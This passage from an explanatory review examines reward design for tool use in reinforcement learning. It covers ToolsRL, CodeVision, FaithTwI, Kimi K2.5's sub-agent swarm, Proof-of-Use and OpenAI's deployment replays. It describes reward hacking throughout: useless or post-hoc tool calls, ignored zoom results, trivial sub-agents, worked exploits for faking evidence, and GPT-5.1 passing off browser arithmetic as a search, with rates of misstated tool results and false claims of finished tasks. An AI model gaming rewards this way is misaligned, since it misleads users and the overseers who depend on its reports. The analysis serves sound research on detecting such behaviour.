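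DeepEyes had no cold start. Its successor, *DeepEyesV2* (2025), can also run code and search the web. It added a cold start after pilot experiments showed that existing models did not use tools reliably.

*PyVision-RL* (2026) adds 0.1 per tool call to the reward for a correct answer, so ten calls double the reward. Because the bonus requires a correct answer, useless calls in failed rollouts earn nothing. In a successful rollout, a useless call earns as much as a useful one, although the paper argues that the condition avoids rewarding unproductive calls.

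### ToolsRL: practising with the tools first

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, tried the DeepEyes bonus in their own setting and found that the model often wrote its answer first and called a tool afterwards. They regard this as reward hacking. The bonus requires a correct answer and a tool call, but it doesn't require the call to come first or to influence the answer.

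Their version of the bonus was worth 1, the same as a correct answer. Suppose a group has two correct rollouts that used a tool, one correct rollout that did not, and one wrong rollout. Ignoring formatting, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the correct rollout without a tool gets an advantage of −0.30. Training therefore discourages a correct answer even though the group also contains a wrong one. ASPO's limit would have prevented this.

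Dong and colleagues' own recipe, ToolsRL, separates the two goals. They also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and gave it tools to zoom, rotate, flip, and draw lines and points. In the first stage, the model earns reward for using the tools accurately. A typical task is to turn a rotated document upright and report which of the resulting images is the right way up. In the second stage, the model answers ordinary questions and can still call tools, but it earns reward only for correct answers and format. Each stage lasts 200 training steps.

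The first stage needs a score for each call, which Dong and colleagues compute from known correct solutions. A rotation or flip scores 1 if the image ends up in the right orientation and 0 otherwise. A line or point loses score in proportion to its distance from the right place. For a zoom, the score is

2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + 0.1 × FP + FN)

where TP is the area of the target inside the crop, FP the area of the crop outside the target, and FN the area of the target that the crop missed. A crop that contains the whole target but is four times as large scores 0.87. Without the factor of 0.1 it would score 0.4. When Dong and colleagues removed that leniency, the model made 2.1 calls per question instead of 3.2 on VisualProbe, a visual search test, and its accuracy fell from 46.3% to 42.9%.

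In the first stage, the reward for a rollout is a format reward plus the average of two scores, that of the best call anywhere in the rollout and that of the call the model names in its answer.

The tool practice led the model to make about three to five calls per question throughout the second stage, even though that stage gave no bonus for calls. A model trained only on answers stayed near one call per question, and the conditional bonus raised that number modestly.

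The table gives each version's scores in percent. "Both at once" means the model trained on tool scores and answers together in a single stage. "Best call" and "named call" are two-stage versions that used only one of the two tool scores in the first stage. The last row is the plain average of the rows above it.

| Test | Original model | Answers only | Conditional bonus | Both at once | Best call | Named call | Full ToolsRL |
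|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA, rotated or flipped | 50.2 | 62.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 60.3 | 65.4 | 77.3 |
| InfoVQA, rotated or flipped | 53.8 | 60.0 | 59.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| InfoVQA, reduced resolution | 50.9 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 61.4 | 71.0 |
| V\*, single object | 78.2 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.2 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 95.6 |
| V\*, several objects | 73.6 | 89.5 | 80.3 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
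| HR-Bench 4K, single object | 83.8 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K, several objects | 56.9 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 53.4 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| VisualProbe | 28.4 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| CharXiv | 41.2 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 41.6 | 44.1 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| ChartQA-Pro | 31.7 | 37.6 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 40.4 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| TableVQA | 66.2 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
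| Average | 55.9 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 67.8 |

(The first three rows use a score that gives partial credit for nearly correct text. The others are accuracies.)

The conditional bonus led to more tool calls but a slightly lower average test score than training on answers alone. It helped on four of the eleven tests, most of all on rotated documents, and hurt on the other seven. Training on tool scores and answers together lowered the average further, and Dong and colleagues report that models trained this way often reverted to text reasoning.

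Full ToolsRL scored about 3.5 points higher on average than training on answers alone. Two of the eleven tests, rotated documents (up 14.7 points) and low-resolution infographics (up 10.8), account for two-thirds of the gain. The average gain on the other nine was about 1.4 points. The large gain on rotated documents makes sense because a model can hardly read an upside-down page without turning it, but rotated infographics improved by only 1.4 points.

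We also can't attribute the whole gain to the number of calls, because ToolsRL had an extra training stage that used information about correct crops and orientations, which the answers-only version never received. Its model may have learned to make better calls as well as more of them.

The two partial versions led to very different numbers of calls. When only the best call counted, the model made very many calls in the first stage, many of them redundant. Dong and colleagues say this version rewards any tool call, useful or not, but under their formula only the highest-scoring call earns anything. The model still has a reason to keep trying, because another attempt can raise the best score and can never lower it. When only the named call counted, the model made few calls. After the second stage, the two versions had almost the same average, 64.0% and 64.1%, both slightly below training on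 answers alone.

In another comparison, the model that made fewer calls scored higher. Dong and colleagues first included upright documents in the rotation training, and the model learned to report that the original image was already correct. It averaged 7.0 calls per question on the rotated documents and scored 67.1%. The model trained only on rotated and flipped documents averaged 4.3 calls and scored 79.4%.

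### Credit that a model can earn only once

In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) reward tool use and answers in the same stage, after a cold start, and limit the total reward for tool calls. Their model, CodeVision, edits images by writing code. Each training question comes with a list of the tools it requires, such as a 90-degree rotation followed by a crop. Each of the N tools on the list is worth 1/N, which the model receives only the first time it uses that tool correctly. With two required tools, the model gets 0.5 for the right rotation and nothing for rotating again.

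A crop can be partly right, so ToolsRL measures its overlap with the target region, from 0 to 1, and rewards only the improvement over the best crop so far. Suppose a model makes four crops with overlaps of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. If cropping is the only required tool, the rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. They total 0.8, the same as the reward for a single crop with an overlap of 0.8, so repeated cropping can't raise the total above the best crop's overlap.

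The model still found ways to exploit these credits. It kept adjusting a crop for tiny improvements when it already had the answer, and it tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn. One-time credit stops a model from earning twice for the same call, but wrong guesses are not penalized, so a model that tries every option is sure to find the one that earns credit. In one example, the model rotated the image correctly on the first attempt, kept rotating it, and answered wrongly because the image was no longer upright.

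Guo and colleagues responded with three penalties of 0.5 each. One applies if the model takes more tool turns than the number of required tools plus one. Another applies if a correct answer relies on a crop that barely overlaps the target, and the third applies if the model rotates or flips an image when the question requires no tools. They also added a bonus for carrying out the required sequence with no extra steps. A model that can't tell which rotation is needed would still gain by trying all three, since the credit of 1 is larger than the penalty of 0.5, but it would earn more by choosing the right rotation first.

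They also reward the use of optional tools, meaning those not on the list, under a condition much like the one for DeepDiver's search bonus. If at most one of eight rollouts succeeds without an optional tool and the rollouts with it have a higher success rate, each successful rollout with the tool receives a bonus equal to the difference between the two rates. A smaller bonus goes to every correct rollout that uses an optional tool, whether or not the tool improved anything.

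To test the recipe, Guo and colleagues built MVToolBench, in which the images are rotated or flipped and the relevant text is tiny. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 26.6% of the questions correctly after the cold start and 60.1% after training with the full reward. It reached 50.7% when trained without any rewards for tool use, and 55.9% when trained without the penalties. Rewarding the right calls therefore improved accuracy on these questions, which were designed to be impossible without tools, but most of the improvement came from the outcome reward and the penalties.

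On V\*, which needs only zooming, the penalties mattered more. With the full reward, the model improved from 71.7% after the cold start to 83.7%, but without the penalties it finished at 71.2%. Guo and colleagues note that zooming often adds only 2 to 5 points on tests of this kind, and that reinforcement learning without tools can match the result.

### Zooming in without using the result

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepEyes and two similar models, PixelReasoner and CodeV, with and without the zoom tool. All three zoomed on more than 94% of questions, but zooming never added more than 3 points of accuracy. On V\*, DeepEyes did slightly better without the tool.

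Zheng and colleagues described a final phase of training in which DeepEyes zooms only when necessary, but the audit makes that hard to believe. Dong and colleagues report that the model averages exactly 1.0 call per question. This looks more like a response to the bonus, which rewards one zoom but not additional ones.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the model at points during it. Its accuracy on V\* without the zoom tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, which means that much of what it learned had nothing to do with zooming. They then replaced the model's first crop with a random part of the image that did not contain the object in question. The model's output described the object as visible in 51.7% of these crops early in training and in all of them by the end.

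Their explanation is that the training questions were too easy to answer from the whole image. A model that already knows the answer gets the full reward for zooming in anywhere and ignoring the result. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the way DeepEyes improved without the tool. It also suggests that rewarding accurate crops may not be enough. CodeV's developers rewarded the model for zooming in on the right region, but it still denied seeing the object in 87.9% of the crops that contained it.

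Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the training questions. Zheng and colleagues had checked only once, before training, whether zooming helped with their questions, but Zhao and colleagues repeat the check as the model improves. The current model answers each question with the whole image alone and with the correct crop added, and they keep the question only if the crop raises its accuracy by a set amount. They also reward the model for answering correctly without zooming when it can already answer a question reliably. The resulting model, FaithTwI, scored 90.1% on V\*, the same as Zheng and colleagues reported for DeepEyes. But when Zhao and colleagues swapped the crops, FaithTwI correctly recognised whether the object was there 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes.

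## A bonus for starting sub-agents: Kimi K2.5

A tool call can also start another language model, called a sub-agent, and give it part of a task. In early 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. In its Agent Swarm mode, the model can divide a task among up to 100 sub-agents. Moonshot gave the model a bonus for starting sub-agents early in training and gradually reduced it to zero. The finished system is faster and more accurate than the same model working alone, but Moonshot's technical report has no experiment that isolates the effect of this bonus.

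### How the orchestrator delegates

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, Moonshot, 2026) calls the model in charge the orchestrator and its helpers sub-agents. The orchestrator can search, browse and run code itself. It also has a tool that creates a sub-agent from a name and a system prompt setting out its role, and another that sends a sub-agent a task. Several sub-agents can work at the same time, and each returns a single message when it is done.

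In one demonstration, the orchestrator received 24 hours of video from a playthrough of the game *Black Myth: Wukong*, split into 32 files. It gave the files to sub-agents, which looked for events such as boss fights. The orchestrator then combined their findings into a web page with a timeline.

Training changes only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen earlier checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). The algorithm treats their messages the way *Search-R1* treats search results, as text that the orchestrator reads but did not write. The Kimi Team froze the sub-agents because the final answer is a poor measure of how well any one of them worked. The answer can be correct even if a sub-agent made a mistake, or wrong even if most of them did good work.

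### Three parts of the reward

The orchestrator's reward is

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the result of the task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and r_finish is the share of sub-agents that finish their tasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale r_parallel and r_finish.

The bonus for starting sub-agents addresses what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator reverts to doing all the work itself. As with searching, training may discourage delegation before the model learns to do it well.

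The reward for finished tasks addresses a problem with the bonus for starting sub-agents. An orchestrator can collect that bonus by starting many sub-agents without dividing the work in any meaningful way. *Kimi K2.5* calls this "spurious parallelism" and describes it as reward hacking, but gives no figures for how often it happened.

### Can trivial subtasks earn the finish payment?

The orchestrator writes both the system prompt and the task for each sub-agent, so it controls how hard the task is to finish. It can probably raise the sub-agents' success rate by assigning trivial tasks, such as reporting today's date, which a sub-agent will almost always complete.

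Suppose r_parallel counts the sub-agents, λ₁ is 0.02 and λ₂ is 1. (These values are invented, since the Kimi Team does not publish the real ones.) An orchestrator that starts four sub-agents on useful work, three of which finish, earns 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83 on top of the reward for its task result. If it starts 20 sub-agents on impossible tasks and none finishes, it earns 0.40, which is less than it earns for the useful work because it gets no finish reward. But if it starts 20 on trivial tasks and all of them finish, it earns 0.40 + 1 = 1.40.

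Raising λ₂ makes unfinished subtasks less attractive, but it doesn't discourage trivial ones. It can also discourage subtasks that are useful but hard, because they are most likely to fail. The Kimi Team argues that the reward for completed subtasks guides the orchestrator towards "valid and effective decompositions", but a subtask can be completed without contributing to the answer.

The technical report doesn't define the rewards precisely enough to show how easy the exploit is. It labels r_parallel an "instantiation reward", which suggests a reward for starting sub-agents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) instead describes it as a reward for genuine speedup over working serially. Under that definition, idle sub-agents would earn nothing. The survey also describes r_finish as a reward for all sub-agents reaching termination.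 That would be easier to earn than a reward for successful completion, because a sub-agent that gives up has also terminated.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) defines its own parallelism reward more explicitly. The reward is 1 if the number of calls in a round meets a threshold and 0 otherwise. This limits what an orchestrator can gain from extra calls, but a useless call still counts towards the threshold.

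### Critical steps

The Kimi Team also changed how it counts the length of a rollout. It divides the rollout into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents that run in parallel. The count, called critical steps, is

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

The orchestrator typically takes one step per stage. If it does a 12-step job alone, the count is 12. If it splits the job into three branches of 4 steps each, the count falls to 1 + 4 = 5, even though the orchestrator and its sub-agents take 13 steps in total. An uneven split into branches of 10, 1 and 1 steps gives 1 + 10 = 11, only one fewer than doing the job alone.

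Adding five idle sub-agents that stop after one step leaves the count for the even split at 5, because the slowest branch still takes 4 steps. An orchestrator could therefore add idle sub-agents to a sensible division of the work and collect any bonus for starting them without raising the count. The count does not include the computing power they use.

The Kimi Team limits rollouts by critical steps in both training and evaluation. With a limit of 8, for example, an orchestrator working alone could not finish the 12-step job, but one that split it evenly could. The outcome reward would then favour delegation without any bonus. The launch post on Kimi's website says the limit is meant to make sequential execution impractical.

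The training tasks also encourage the orchestrator to delegate, although the prompts do not tell it to. They include searches across many independent sources, questions with several lines of reasoning, analysis of long documents and large-scale file downloads. A single agent would struggle to complete them within the limits on steps and tool calls.

### Reducing the bonus to zero

Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that the final model is optimised for the task result alone. *R1-Searcher* similarly dropped its search bonus, but did so in one step after the first stage.

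Under GRPO, a shrinking bonus would keep its full effect in uniform groups until it was practically zero. The algorithm in *Kimi K2.5* avoids this because it subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

If four rollouts all fail and two of them earned the bonus, a bonus of 0.1 gives those two an advantage of +0.05 and the other two −0.05. A bonus of 0.001 gives +0.0005 and −0.0005. In a group split evenly between success and failure, the task result alone gives +0.5 and −0.5, so reducing the bonus from 0.1 to 0.001 shrinks its effect from a tenth of that size to a thousandth. This assumes that Moonshot trained the orchestrator with the algorithm as printed, but the Kimi Team says only that the swarm training is built on it.

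According to the survey, removing the two extra rewards late in training means that the orchestrator can no longer gain reward by starting too many sub-agents or padding the parallel work. This does remove the incentive, but the habit may remain. If the orchestrator has learned to add trivial sub-agents that don't affect the answer, neither the task result nor the critical-step count gives it a reason to stop.

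The Kimi Team also mentions a reward for staying within a token budget. This might discourage the orchestrator from starting sub-agents, because writing instructions for each one uses tokens. But the team does not say in the technical report whether that reward applied to the swarm training.

### What the results measure

The Kimi Team compared K2.5 with and without Agent Swarm on three tests. BrowseComp consists of difficult research questions that require browsing the web. WideSearch requires collecting information from many sources and is scored by item-level F1, which falls when an answer leaves out correct items or includes wrong ones. The third test, Moonshot's own, includes tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

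| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with Agent Swarm | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 37.0 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 | 45.8 |

(The technical report's introduction gives 72.8 instead of 72.7 for K2.5 alone on WideSearch.)

Agent Swarm was also 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent on WideSearch. The Kimi Team measured how long each took to reach a given F1 score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. The swarm's longest time was more than two and a half times its shortest, so the technical report's description of it as nearly constant is generous.

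These results measure the whole system, including the benefit of giving each sub-agent its own context (the text a model can take into account at once). On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100. The single agent that scored 60.6% had one context, and any task that overflowed it counted as a failure. When the Kimi Team let the single agent discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which reduced the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The Kimi Team presents the swarm as a way of managing context, and context management may explain most of the gain on this test.

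The bonus is even harder to assess because the technical report gives no values for λ₁ and λ₂, no schedule for reducing them and no comparison with an orchestrator trained without the bonus. The survey concludes that Moonshot has disclosed too little for others to reproduce the training. To measure its effect, researchers would have to train two orchestrators on the same tasks with the same limit on critical steps, one of them with λ₁ set to zero. The limit and the choice of tasks might be enough to prevent serial collapse without the bonus.

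A graph in the technical report shows accuracy and average parallelism rising together during training. If parallelism kept rising while the bonus shrank, the task result and the step limit were probably sustaining it by then. But the graph can't show whether the bonus was necessary at the start, and without the schedule we can't tell how large the bonus was at any point on the curve.

*SwarmBench* (2026), an independent test, measured how many sub-agents various orchestrators ran at once and how much time this saved compared with running the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer but saved at least as much time by this measure. Some of K2.5's sub-agents may have added little, but uneven branches or time spent waiting could also explain the result. The comparison is weak evidence about the bonus because the two models differ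 in many other ways.

### Later versions

In Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, Moonshot expanded the swarm to as many as 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. In the announcement on Kimi's website, Moonshot reports 86.3% on BrowseComp with the swarm and 83.2% without it. This 3.1-point gap is close to the 3.5-point gap for K2.5 when the single agent could discard its history, as K2.6's single agent could. On WideSearch, K2.6 scored 80.8% in a table row that isn't labeled as using the swarm, which is higher than K2.5's score with its swarm. Moonshot does not discuss the training reward in the announcement.

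Moonshot's help page for K2.6, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, lists the quality of the final result, "true parallelism achieved" and the completion rate of subtasks as parts of the reward. In August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page still described a three-part reward and warned of meaningless subtasks created to game the metrics. This suggests that Moonshot kept the basic design, but neither page gives a formula or weights, so Moonshot could have changed how it calculates the reward without changing the wording.

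## Tool calls made for the reward and not for the answer: GPT-5.1 and Proof-of-Use

A model working alone can make tool calls that earn reward but contribute nothing to its answer, much as Kimi's orchestrator could start sub-agents just to collect a bonus. OpenAI found this in a released product, GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic and behaved as if it had searched the web. Researchers at Renmin University of China and the phone maker OPPO studied a related problem, in which small research agents retrieve information and then ignore it. Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, rewards a model for showing that it used the evidence. In principle, though, a model could earn the full reward with evidence that played no part in its answer.

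### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls GPT-5.1's behaviour *calculator hacking*. Suppose a user asks how much $12,000 will grow to in 15 years at 7% a year. The model could send the calculation to the browser tool, get back about $33,100 and present this step as a search. The number is right, so a reward for correct answers would not penalise this. But the model misleads the user about where the number came from, because it did not look anything up.

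Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method for catching such behaviour before release:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
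4. Write a grading prompt for each kind, and have a language model measure how often it occurs.
5. After the release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

The researchers applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. They used only conversations whose users allow OpenAI to train on their data, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. When looking for deception, the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also read the model's hidden reasoning.

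Many safety tests use prompts chosen to provoke a failure that developers already know about, and few developers would have thought to test for a browser being used as a calculator. Replay can reveal a failure that nobody anticipated, even if it never appeared in the older conversations, because the new model writes the reply. Models also struggle to tell a replay from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all conventional tests.

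OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with calculator hacking, which replay had not prevented. Williams and colleagues ran the GPT-5.1 simulation retrospectively and found that their audit would have revealed the behaviour. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate, which suggests that the behaviour comes from the model and doesn't depend on how people used ChatGPT in late 2025. But WildChat was much less predictive overall of the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and longer tasks, which include calculator hacking.

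### How common it was

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The highest rate that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4 is 322 per 100,000 replies (about one in 310), for made-up facts. If both publications use the same measurements, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was more common than that.

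The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the next two models. The forecast comes from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
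| Presenting facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

Calculator hacking had become rare by GPT-5.2, at about one reply in 9,000, but rose to about one in 2,800 with GPT-5.4. The samples contained roughly 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, so these rates correspond to about 22 and 250 cases, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new model may not fully explain the increase. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied substantially from week to week under the same model, and OpenAI also changes a model's instructions after release.

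All these rates are calculated over every reply, including those in which the model never used the browser. If the model browsed in one reply out of ten, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would mean that about 0.35% of the replies with browsing involved calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues do not report how often the model browsed.

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 behaviours they tracked. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3. But the same replay predicted the rise in misstated tool results almost exactly.

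Williams and colleagues attribute the large error mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product. Tool calls are especially hard to replay because web pages and files change, and an unreleased model should not act on live systems. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without these resources, the rate was 11.6%. The researchers tested this method on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, so we don't know whether it would have corrected the forecast for calculator hacking.

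OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in March, still lists the behaviour among its deception tests, as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". OpenAI concluded that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. The next report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), describes another round of replays, in which some kinds of deception were more common than with GPT-5.4 and others were less common. The report individually discusses only one of these kinds, made-up facts.

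### What kind of reward could have caused it

OpenAI classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, and Sheahan and Carroll write that GPT-5.1 "learned to invoke search superficially". But OpenAI's three publications of June 2026 do not describe the reward that taught the model to do this. They don't say whether it was a bonus for each browser call, a bonus given only when the answer was correct, or a grader's preference for answers that looked researched. They also don't give its size or the training tasks on which the model earned it.

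Giving a bonus only when the answer is correct, as DeepEyes does, would not help much here, because a model that uses the browser as a calculator often gets the right answer. DeepDiver's stricter condition would help more, because it withholds the bonus if any rollout succeeds without searching, and a capable model can do a lot of arithmetic without a browser.

The label in the GPT-5.4 report suggests that citations played a part. A model that finds web pages may have to cite them, and a grader can check whether the pages support the answer. A calculation counts as browser use but produces no page to cite. If training rewarded browsing and penalized bad citations, calculator hacking would be an easy way to earn the reward and avoid the penalty. This is speculation, since OpenAI does not explain the label.

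OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without a particular reward to show that the reward caused the behaviour. The low rate in GPT-5.2 is consistent with a corrected reward, but GPT-5.2 may differ from GPT-5.1 in many other ways.

### Two ways of calling tools without using them

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the term *tool-call hacking* for cases where a model earns a high reward with well-formed tool calls and correct answers, although its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. They limit the term to tools that retrieve information. Failed code usually produces a wrong value or an error message, but a model can ignore a retrieved page without leaving any obvious trace.

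They start from a typical reward for research agents:

reward = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of correct formatting. As with DeepEyes, a model that already knows the answer can earn the full reward while ignoring what the tool returns.

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards like this mainly reward the act of calling a tool. Their formula doesn't quite support that, because it has no term that rewards a call. But it doesn't distinguish useful calls from useless ones, and GRPO then reinforces every call in a successful rollout equally. If one tool happens to appear in many early successes, the model may come to use it for everything, which is roughly how they explain the first of their two patterns.

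That pattern is the overuse of a few tools. Ma and colleagues measure it by how evenly a model spreads its calls:

evenness = −(sum of pᵢ × log pᵢ) ÷ log K

where K is the number of tools and pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. The result is 1 if the model uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one.

This figure fell while they trained DeepResearcher, the web-research model that Shi and colleagues compared with DeepDiver. They also trained DeepResearcher+, a version with an additional source of information. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages. If the remaining 2.2% went to a third tool, the evenness of its calls was about 0.22.

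A low figure doesn't prove that the calls were useless. Web search may be the best tool for most of these questions, and a model that chose tools at random would score close to 1. The accuracy figures are better evidence. With the extra source, DeepResearcher+ did worse than DeepResearcher on five of seven tests, so it seems to have handled the larger choice of tools badly.

The second pattern is reasoning that does not depend on the retrieved evidence. To show this, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information and wrote what it would check next. The model trained with Proof-of-Use marked the response as unhelpful and wrote that it would try another tool.

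Ma and colleagues say they saw this contrast consistently, but they print one example and don't say how often it occurred. Their evidence that the behaviour is common is much weaker than OpenAI's, which comes from hundreds of thousands of real replies, or than the percentages Zhao and colleagues obtained by swapping image crops. Ma and colleagues' account of the cause is easier to check, because they publish the reward formulas and use a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers can train. It is unclear whether the same reward would have the same effect on a model as large as GPT-5.1.

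### How Proof-of-Use rewards evidence

Ma and colleagues give every retrieved page or paragraph an identifier. After each tool call, the model must begin its next piece of reasoning by stating whether the results were helpful and, if so, which of them it is using. The reward then has three parts:

reward = (citation + sensitivity + answer) ÷ 3

A rollout with invalid formatting gets −1 instead.

The citation part checks each of these statements. A step earns +1 if the statement is well formed, the identifiers exist, and the verdict matches the citations ("yes" with at least one source or "no" with none). Otherwise it earns −1. The citation reward is the average over all steps after the first, or 0 if the model answered without calling a tool. Because this checks only the form, a model could cite any page in the list and still earn +1.

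The sensitivity part tests whether the verdict depends on the text. The software picks one correctly labelled step at random. If the model had said "yes", the software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text, and the model earns the fall in its probability of saying "yes". A fall from 90% to 20% earns 0.7. If the model had said "no", the software replaces one of the results with an invented passage that looks relevant, and the model earns the increase in that probability. The invented passage need not be true, so this second test rewards the model for recognising relevance, not for spotting falsehoods.

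The answer part combines two scores:

answer = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

GPT-4o-mini judges how well the cited evidence supports the answer. The support score is 0 if the agent made no tool call or never produced a valid citation statement. A language model also judges correctness by comparing the answer with the reference answer.

The weight α starts high and falls as the model improves:

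α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c)))

where c is a running average of correctness, τ is the level at which both scores count equally, and κ controls how abruptly the weight shifts. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, α would be 0.88 at an average correctness of 30% and 0.12 at 70%. Early in training, the model therefore learns mainly to give answers that its sources support, and later to give correct ones.

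### Can a model fake the evidence?

The formulas allow this. The table shows the reward for six rollouts, assuming that α is 0.5, that every rollout with a search earns 0.7 for sensitivity, and that an answer with no cited evidence gets no credit for support.

| Rollout | Citation | Sensitivity | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from memory, no search | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Wrong, after a useless search marked "no" | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.57 |
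| Right from memory, after a useless search marked "no" | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, but supported by the cited page | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Right from memory, citing a page that agrees | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Right because of the cited page | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |

The last two rollouts earn the same reward. A model that can answer without searching can still search for a page that agrees with its answer, correctly mark the page as relevant and cite it. The citation is accurate, but the answer would have been the same without the page. The sensitivity test doesn't detect this because it measures only the verdict on the search results. To detect it, the software could replace the cited page with one that gives a different answer and check whether the model's answer changes. This test would be closer to Ma and colleagues' definition of tool-call hacking, which covers final answers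 as well as reasoning steps.

In the first two rows, a wrong answer after a useless search earns more than three times as much as a right answer from memory. With a sensitivity reward of 0, the wrong answer would still earn 0.33, about twice as much. Changing α doesn't reverse the order, because a right answer without a search can earn at most a third of a point, and the citation reward alone is worth that much. Proof-of-Use therefore contains a call bonus that doesn't depend on a correct answer, although Ma and colleagues don't describe it as one.

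This bonus probably encourages unnecessary calls. In a group where every answer is correct, GRPO would discourage the rollouts that answered from memory. The cold start probably encourages unnecessary calls too, because Ma and colleagues kept only example rollouts with at least three reasoning steps, and therefore at least two calls. They report how the trained model divided its calls among the tools, but not how many calls it made per question.

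Ma and colleagues did not test whether the trained model faked its evidence, so none of this shows that it did. A page that only confirms what the model remembers can also still help a reader check the answer. More recent work has continued to look for a way to reward the contribution of each call. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, argues that earlier training methods mostly do not specify what evidence a given call should provide.

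### Did rewarding evidence improve the answers?

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They first trained it to imitate rollouts generated by GPT-5, then used GRPO with eight rollouts per question. The model could take up to ten reasoning steps, and each search returned five results.

They tested it on 512 questions from each of six datasets and all 125 in Bamboogle. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct, with the word-overlap score in brackets. "Imitation only" is the Proof-of-Use model before reinforcement learning.

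| Test | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ | Imitation only | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 (52.8) | 61.7 (50.3) | 45.5 (42.2) | 67.2 (54.9) |
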